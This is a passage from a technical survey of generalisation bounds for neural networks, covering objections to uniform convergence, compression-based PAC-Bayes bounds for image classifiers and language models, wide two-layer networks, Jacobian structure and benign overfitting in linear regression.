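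However, the original weight matrix W and its low-rank replacement may act differently on new inputs. Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and the training data produce only the activations (1, 1) and (2, 2). The rank-1 replacement, with every entry equal to ½, leaves both unchanged. But if a new input produces the activation (1, 0), W returns (1, 0) and the replacement returns (0.5, 0.5). The bound then limits only the error of the replacement network.

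To bound the original network's error, we also need to know how often it and the replacement disagree on new inputs. The original's error rate is at most the replacement's plus the rate of disagreement. We could estimate this disagreement from fresh, unlabelled inputs. Yu and Wu's compression experiment suggests that it can be small, since accuracy hardly fell. But their compressed network still had tens of millions of parameters, far too many for these bounds to be useful.

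Ledent and colleagues believe that a substantially modified version of their proof could use low-rank activations directly. It would require choosing the thresholds for all layers together, because changing one layer also changes the inputs to the next.

### An objection to uniform convergence

Better constants and a proof for activations might still not be enough to explain generalisation. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs linear classifiers and neural networks for which uniform convergence fails even on the smallest relevant class, which contains only the classifiers that gradient descent produces. These classifiers all have a test error below a small ε, but the tightest bound that two-sided uniform convergence can give on their generalisation gap is still larger than 1 − ε.

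A simplified linear example shows how this can happen. Each input consists of a signal, which is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and noise, which is a random vector with a million dimensions and a squared length of about 200. After one step of gradient descent from zero on 100 examples, the weights are proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label.

On a new input, the signal contributes 100 (in suitable units) towards the correct answer. The noise typically contributes only about 2 in either direction, because random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the classifier is almost always right. If we reverse the sign of the noise in the 100 training inputs, the signal still contributes 100, but each input's noise now contributes about −200 because the weights contain the original noise. The classifier then gets all 100 wrong.

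The noise is symmetric, so the modified dataset was as likely to be drawn as the original. A two-sided bound must hold for almost all datasets and for every classifier in the class. This includes this classifier on the modified dataset, where its error is 100% although its expected error is almost zero, so the bound must be close to 1. This gap is harmless because the classifier does better on new data than on the modified dataset, but the usual measures of a class's size limit deviations in both directions.

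The classifier has a single output, so its weight matrix already has rank 1 and low rank does not help here. The problem is the noise that the weights have fitted along that one direction.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that this result does not contradict the classical theorem that a classification or regression problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Learnability is a property of a whole learning problem, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter's result concerns a particular algorithm on a particular data distribution.

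However, in a later thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan notes that uniform convergence might still work when gradient descent includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. This possibility matters for rank-based bounds because weight decay is one of the main causes of low-rank weights.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) proposes applying uniform convergence to a surrogate instead of the learned classifier. The surrogate may fit the training data less well, but it belongs to a class with a uniformly small generalisation gap. A separate argument bounds the difference between the surrogate's error and the learned classifier's. In the example above, a natural surrogate keeps the weight on the signal and sets the weights on the noise to zero. It makes almost the same predictions as the learned classifier on new inputs,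 and reversing the noise does not affect it. The low-rank replacement for a network with low-rank activations could also serve as a surrogate, if its predictions rarely differ from the original's on new inputs.

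## Generalisation bounds that project onto a low-dimensional subspace

Rank-based bounds count the free parameters of each weight matrix separately. Another approach treats all of a network's parameters as one vector and confines it to a low-dimensional subspace, though the individual matrices may still have full rank. Some of the resulting bounds are non-trivial for realistic networks. Related arguments rely instead on the few important directions in the inputs or in the network's outputs.

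### The cost of choosing a subspace

Suppose we write a network's million parameters as θ = θ₀ + Pw, as in the intrinsic-dimension experiments, and that w has 1,000 trainable entries. If we fix the starting point θ₀ and the matrix P before seeing the data, training changes only w. If we then round each entry of w to one of 16 values (4 bits), there are 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible networks.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound from the previous section then limits the generalisation gap to about 0.17. Storing all million parameters at 4 bits each would give a vacuous bound of about 5.3. The total number of parameters no longer affects the bound, but the subspace must still contain a network that fits the training data.

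If training also determines the subspace, the class must include the networks in every subspace that training could have produced. The matrix P has a billion entries, and storing them at 4 bits each raises the limit to about 167. Storing even one learned direction, which has a million entries, takes as much space as storing the whole network. A low-dimensional training path, such as those Xu found in small transformers, therefore does not by itself give a useful bound.

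If we list a million random subspaces in advance and choose the best one during training, recording that choice takes only 20 bits, so the bound of 0.17 hardly changes.

More generally, we can assign every network a binary code before seeing the data, such that no code is the beginning of another. The bound then holds with ln K replaced by the length of the trained network's code times ln 2. A network that compresses to few bits therefore has a small bound on its generalisation gap, even if many others in the class do not compress well. This is a simple case of a PAC-Bayes bound, which depends on how far the result of training departs from a prior over networks fixed in advance.

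### Compressed image classifiers

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, trained image classifiers in random subspaces. They rounded the coordinates to a few learned values and gave the more common values shorter codes. The code length includes the list of values and the choice of settings such as the subspace's dimension. The table gives their best upper bounds on the test error at 95% confidence. The last column gives the bounds from pruning the network (removing its smallest weights) instead of training it in a subspace.

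| Dataset | Coordinates | Compressed size | Error bound | Error bound with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 47.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 2,500 | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 54.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,500 | 1.3 KB | 36.1% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,500 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 99.9% |

The bounds are non-trivial, but most are far above the error rates of good classifiers. The compressed CIFAR-10 network takes up 1.2 KB, or about 2.8 bits per coordinate, and the finite-class formula would allow a generalisation gap of about 26 percentage points. More than half of the 58.2% bound therefore probably comes from errors on the training images, which the compressed network fits poorly.

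Unlike bounds that count parameters, these bounds distinguish true labels from random ones. With shuffled labels, the bound was 100% at every subspace dimension. Lotfi and colleagues prove that this must happen, because a short description of a network that fits the labels is also a short description of the labels, and almost no random list of labels has a short description. With ten classes, a random label carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so a network that fits all the labels must have a code of about 3.3 bits per example. This makes the finite-class bound about 1.07 for any number of examples.

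The starting point θ₀ can come from earlier training on other data. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. The bound is still valid because θ₀ does not depend on the CIFAR-10 images, but it explains only the fine-tuning.

They also used 80% of the CIFAR-10 images to find θ₀ and computed the bound on the other 20%, which lowered the bound to 16.6%. But the best subspace dimension was then zero, so the stage that the bound covers involved no learning and amounted to an ordinary test on held-out images.

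The low dimension in these experiments is imposed by the choice of parameters, not by the optimiser. Mini-batch noise is not needed for bounds of this strength. Replacing SGD with full-batch gradient descent changed them only from 11.55% to 11.20% on MNIST, and from 74.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

### From subspaces to other codes in language models

The same method is harder to apply to language models because the words in a document are not independent examples and the usual loss, the negative log probability of the correct token, has no upper limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) treats whole documents as the examples and mixes the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, which limits the loss on any token.

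To compress the model, they combined a random subspace with LoRA. The trainable numbers w determine the entries of LoRA's thin matrices, whose products are added to random initial weights. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for the pretraining of large language models. The results for GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, are in bits per token:

| Model | Bound | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
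| LoRA and random subspace | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The model with the best bound is a poor language model. It typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,500 (a loss of 10.53 bits), compared with about 1 in 20 for the ordinary model, and it often generates ungrammatical text. The ordinary model's bound is vacuous. For larger models of up to 849 million parameters, the combined method gave slightly better bounds, between 11.95 and 12.10 bits.

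Later bounds count tokens instead of documents as data points, which allows much longer codes. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, did this with a concentration inequality for dependent data. They obtained a non-vacuous bound for LLaMA2-70B on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens by only rounding the weights after training, without using a subspace.

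At 2 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 billion bits to describe, and the complexity term is roughly 0.20 times the range of the loss. If the model's predictions are mixed with 10% uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 32,000, this range is about 18 bits. The penalty is then about 3.6 bits per token, compared with a loss of 15 bits per token for random guessing.

The guarantee is narrower than usual because it covers only new draws of the next token after contexts in the training data, not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it is still informative because many different tokens can follow most contexts.

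Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by using how much the loss varies. Its largest term is roughly

(bits per parameter) × (parameters per training token) × ln 2 × ln V,

where V is the vocabulary size. Training that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation needs about 20 tokens per parameter. With 4 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, this term is about 1.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For a typical model stored at 3 bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues estimate that all the terms add up to about 1.8 nats, on top of a training loss of about 2. Random guessing gives about 11.

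The largest term does not shrink as the model grows, if the bits per parameter and tokens per parameter stay the same. To reduce it, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, encode the training process instead of the final weights. A teacher model learns from real text, while a student model trains on text that it generates itself:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches from a known random seed.
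2. The teacher selects one, using a rule that makes the selected batches follow the teacher's own distribution.
3. The code records only the number of the selected batch.
4. The student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the code and the seed can repeat the training and recover the student exactly, without the teacher. Each step adds about as many bits to the code as the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions for the batch, so it adds few bits when the predictions nearly agree. The code length does not depend directly on the number of parameters.

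For models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the code took about 1 bit per parameter, and larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. At exactly 1 bit per parameter, the largest term above is about 0.37 nats instead of 1.5. The resulting bounds are the tightest so far for language models with around a billion parameters, and are lower than those from an idealised 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. Larger models also had better bounds when the amount of training text was fixed.

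The most successful bounds for language models have moved away from low-dimensional subspaces. Qiu and colleagues point out that a model with billions of parameters must be highly compressible if it has trained on only a few examples, although its weights are typically neither sparse nor low-rank. Such a model has a short description because little information has entered it since initialisation. Low rank is one way to obtain a short description, but it is not required.

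### A subspace learned from other tasks

A learned subspace need not loosen a generalisation bound if it is learned from data separate from the data used in the bound. Gauch, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Learning by Dimensionality Reduction in Gradient Space*, use this idea to learn a new task from a few examples. Their method, SubGD, trains a network on many related tasks, records the updates, and finds the directions in which they were largest. On the new task, it uses a matrix Ĉ to project each gradient onto these directions and take larger steps in those where the earlier updates were larger.

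For m examples of the new task, they prove a bound on the generalisation gap of

ζ · √((rank(Ĉ) · (‖θ − θ₀‖₁ + ln l) + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where ζ is an unspecified constant, l limits how fast the loss can change with the network's output, and ‖θ − θ₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in the parameters. The bound is valid even if the new task is unrelated to the old ones, but then the network may be unable to fit the new examples within the subspace.

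The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, but the distance ‖θ − θ₀‖₁ can grow with it. If a million parameters each change by 0.001, this distance is 1,000. The proof also limits the distance in advance, fixes the last layer and assumes normalised starting weights. Even in a favourable case, with rank 5, a distance of 2, l = 1 and 20 examples, the bound is about 0.85ζ for a loss that never exceeds 1. The bound shows why a smaller subspace could help, but it is too loose to be useful with so few examples.

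Gauch and colleagues trained a network to continue sine waves. With five examples of a new wave, SubGD had a mean squared error of 0.065, compared with 0.301 for ordinary gradient descent from the same starting weights. With 20 examples, SubGD's advantage disappeared, and the errors were 0.023 and 0.022. The tasks suited the method because the waves differed in only two parameters, amplitude and phase.

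### Hidden directions in wide two-layer networks

The bounds so far require someone to supply the subspace. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, study networks that can benefit from low-dimensional structure in the inputs even when no one specifies where it is. Their networks have one output and classify inputs into two classes, labelled 1 and −1. Each network averages the outputs of many neurons, and each neuron computes b · max(0, a·x + c), where a, b and c are trainable. In the limit of infinite width, a distribution over neurons replaces the list of neurons.

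With the logistic loss, the weights grow without limit, so the theorem concerns the direction in which they grow. Under the assumptions listed below, gradient flow on both layers converges in direction to a maximum-margin classifier. Among all functions f with variation norm at most 1, this classifier maximises the smallest value of y·f(x) over the training examples. The variation norm of a function is the smallest average squared length of the neurons' weights among all infinitely wide networks that compute it.

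The variation norm does not depend on the input's dimension. If a function depends only on two hidden directions, a network can represent it with neurons that all point within that plane, and the norm is the same as if the input had only two dimensions. The class of functions with variation norm at most 1 contains neurons that point in every direction, yet for inputs of bounded length its Rademacher complexity is of order 1/√n for n examples, so the bound already accounts for the choice of directions.

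Training only the output layer leads to a different norm. The neurons' incoming weights are then random and fixed, and a function g assigns an outgoing weight to each direction. The norm is the root-mean-square of g over all directions. If only a share q of the directions is useful and g is zero on the rest, g must be 1/q on the useful ones to have the same effect as a weight of 1 spread over all directions. Its norm is then 1/√q, which is 100 when q is 0.0001. In many dimensions, only a tiny share of random directions lie close to any given plane, so concentrating g on that plane makes the norm very large. If both layers train, the neurons' incoming weights can rotate towards the plane.

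To measure hidden structure, Chizat and Bach define the projected interclass distance:

Δᵣ = max over P of min over pairs with yᵢ ≠ yⱼ of ‖Pxᵢ − Pxⱼ‖,

where P ranges over the orthogonal projections onto r dimensions. In other words, we look for the r-dimensional view in which the closest two examples from different classes are as far apart as possible.

For example, suppose one class consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In the full plane, the closest points from different classes are 2 apart, so Δ₂ = 2. Projecting onto the first coordinate axis makes points from both classes coincide, but projecting onto the diagonal line through (1, 1) puts one class at about ±1.41 and the other at 0, so Δ₁ is about 1.41. One dimension preserves most of the separation, although no straight line separates the two classes in the plane.

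If every input has length at most R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the test error of the maximum-margin classifier is at most

(C/√n) · (R/Δᵣ)^((r+3)/(2−ε)) + √(ln B / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here ε is any number between 0 and 1, and C depends only on r and ε. B grows only with the logarithm of R and of R/Δᵣ. The value of Δᵣ in the formula belongs to the whole data distribution, and the distance in the training sample must be at least as large. (The published theorem prints this inequality the other way round, but the proof needs it in this direction.)

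The input dimension d does not appear in the exponent when both layers are trained. If only the output layer is trained, the same bound holds with r = d. For example, if R/Δ = 4, r = 2, d = 15 and ε is close to 0, the power of R/Δ is 4^2.5 = 32 when both layers are trained and 4⁹ ≈ 262,000 when only the output layer is. These figures compare upper bounds and omit the constants C, which differ between the two cases.

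The bound can still depend on the dimension d through R. If we add irrelevant coordinates of constant size, R grows like √d, so with r = 2 a fourfold increase in d makes the main term about 5.7 times as large. For example, the bound is vacuous on the four-cluster task of Frei and colleagues, where a network fitted its training data but did no better than chance on new data. Their condition that the inputs be nearly orthogonal forces (R/Δ)² to be at least of order n, so the main term is at least of order √n even for r = 1.

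In experiments with 1,000 ReLU neurons, Chizat and Bach arranged nine clusters in a plane and added irrelevant coordinates, in some cases 13 or more. Training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer. But the bound is far from explaining the actual error. By their estimates, R/Δ₂ could be as high as 31 in 15 dimensions, and with C = 1 the main term would then fall below 1 only with about 29 million examples, compared with the few hundred used in the experiments.

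The result on training relies on several assumptions:

- The network is infinitely wide, and its initial neurons cover all directions. The theorem does not say how many neurons are enough.
- Training follows gradient flow on a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss.
- The neurons' outputs are differentiable in their weights. This includes squared ReLU but excludes ordinary ReLU. A separate theorem for ReLU requires a continuous distribution of inputs and a further condition that the paper itself calls arguably too strong.
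- The normalised distribution of neurons converges, and so do the relative weights that the loss gives to the training examples. Chizat and Bach assume this convergence and do not prove it.

The theorem also gives no limit on the training time, so the generalisation bound applies only to the endpoint of training, not to a network stopped after a known number of steps. A convergence rate is available only for simpler cases where the neurons' directions stay fixed. With large initial weights and small steps, a simulated network first approached the maximum-margin solution of a model that is linear in its parameters, and moved towards the solution that the theorem predicts only much later.

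In this argument, the data have the low-dimensional structure, and gradient flow biases training towards a small norm. The theorem does not show that the final weight matrix has low rank, or that the classifier completely ignores the irrelevant coordinates.

### Fast and slow directions in the Jacobian

A network's Jacobian also separates a few important directions from many others. It has one row per training output and one column per parameter, and each entry measures how strongly that parameter affects that output. (The training Jacobian in the earlier experiments instead relates final weights to initial weights.) *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure of the Jacobian* (Oymak, Fabian and colleagues, 2019) splits the space of training outputs at a chosen singular value into an information space, which contains the directions with larger singular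 values, and a nuisance space, which contains the rest.

If the Jacobian stays almost constant, gradient flow on the squared loss shrinks the error along a direction with singular value s in proportion to e^(−s²t). Suppose s is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. At t = 0.1, only about 0.005% of the error remains in the first direction and 99.9% in the second. Stopping training then fits the part of the labels in the information space and almost none of the part in the nuisance space.

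The weights also have to move much further to fit the nuisance space, where the singular values are small. Removing an error of 1 along a direction with singular value s requires a movement of 1/s, which is 0.1 when s = 10 and 10 when s = 0.1. The bound for a network with one hidden layer adds the unfitted part of the labels to a term that grows with the distance moved and shrinks as 1/√n. Lowering the singular-value cutoff reduces the unfitted part but increases the movement. The bound is tightest when most of the label vector lies along directions with large singular values.

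In experiments with deep networks, Oymak and colleagues found a few large singular values and many small ones. Most of the true label vector lay in the information space, while label noise fell mainly in the nuisance space. This explains why early stopping can help with noisy labels.

The bound applies to the network as trained by gradient descent, with no compression afterwards. The split comes from the initial Jacobian, which depends on the inputs and starting weights but not on the labels. However, the proof requires the Jacobian to stay close to its initial value, so the bound applies only when the network behaves almost like a linear model during training, unlike the setting of Chizat and Bach, where neurons change direction.

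### Fitting noise harmlessly in linear regression

In linear regression, we can compare a low-dimensional solution with one that fits every noisy target. Suppose the inputs have independent components with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and the true relation depends only on the first k. If we know these k directions and project the inputs onto them, ordinary regression has an excess error of about σ²k/n, where n is the number of training examples and σ² is the variance of the target noise. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, this is 1% of σ².

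Gradient descent from zero on the full inputs instead finds the shortest weight vector that fits all n targets, including their noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020), Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler determine when this solution still predicts well. Up to constant factors, noise adds an error of

σ² · (k/n + n/Rₖ), where Rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², with both sums over i > k.

Rₖ is an effective count of the directions that remain after the split at k. It equals p when p directions remain with equal variance, and is smaller when their variances are unequal. The formula requires enough remaining directions to fit the noise, and a matching lower bound shows that a better proof could not remove this requirement.

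When the remaining variances all equal λ, we can derive the term n/Rₖ as follows. The part of each input in the p weak directions has a squared length of about pλ, and for large p these parts are nearly perpendicular for different examples. The solution can therefore fit an error of εᵢ on example i by adding εᵢ/(pλ) times the weak part of that example's input. On a new input, each addition contributes a random amount with variance σ²/p, so n additions contribute a total variance of σ²n/p.

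With 1,000 examples and a million weak directions, fitting the noise adds only about 0.1% of σ² to the test error, on top of the 1% from the ten strong directions. With 2,000 weak directions, it adds about 50%. If each variance is instead half the previous one, Rₖ is 3 for every k, so no choice of k makes the noise harmless, even though the inputs are close to low-dimensional.

The extra directions must also be weak, or they will absorb the true signal. Together, p extra directions of variance λ act like an explicit penalty of strength pλ on the strong directions. If a strong direction has variance 1 and there are 1,000 examples, the solution recovers about 1,000/(1,000 + pλ) of its true weight. With a million extra directions of variance 0.00001, pλ is 10 and the solution recovers 99%. If their variance is 0.001 instead, pλ is 1,000 and the solution recovers half.

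When a model interpolates noisy data, a few strong directions can therefore explain why it learns the signal, but not why fitting the noise does little harm. The data must also have many weak directions over which the noise can spread. Projecting these weak directions away leaves predictions on new inputs almost unchanged, but the model no longer fits the training targets exactly.

### Guarantees for the trained model and for a substitute

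The arguments differ in which model their guarantees cover:

| Argument | Model covered by the guarantee | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace and rounding | The compressed network | It performs much worse than an ordinary one |
| Rounding a trained language model | The rounded model, mixed with uniform guessing | New contexts, and the original model |
| Coding the training process | The student, mixed with uniform guessing | New contexts, and the teacher |
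| Subspace from other tasks | The network trained in that subspace | The constant and the distance moved |
| Wide two-layer networks | The limit of gradient flow | Convergence, width and training time |
| Jacobian split | The network at early stopping | Jacobians that change substantially |
| Benign overfitting | The exact solution of linear regression | Nonlinear networks |

We can learn little about the original model from a bound on a substitute model unless the two perform similarly on new data. For GPT-2 small, the compressed model's loss on new text was more than twice the ordinary model's. The gap is much smaller for rounded models, where Finzi and colleagues put the typical increase in training loss at about 0.1 nats. But this is an increase on the training text, so it does not by itself limit the difference on new text.

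*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) includes a theorem that bounds the original model's expected loss by the sum of a simpler surrogate's training loss, the measured difference in loss between the two models, and terms for sampling error and the surrogate's complexity. If the surrogate uses at most P concepts from a fixed pool of m, the complexity term replaces ln K with P·ln(em/P). With 100 concepts from a pool of 10,000 and 50,000 examples, this term adds only about 0.075 times the maximum loss to the bound.

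The theorem accounts only for simple sampling error in the measured difference and adds no penalty for choosing the models. This is valid only if the models being compared do not depend on the sample used to measure the difference. For image classifiers, that sample can consist of fresh unlabelled images, as in the earlier proposal for low-rank activations. For a language model, fresh text already contains the correct next tokens, so the same sample could be used to measure the original model's loss directly.
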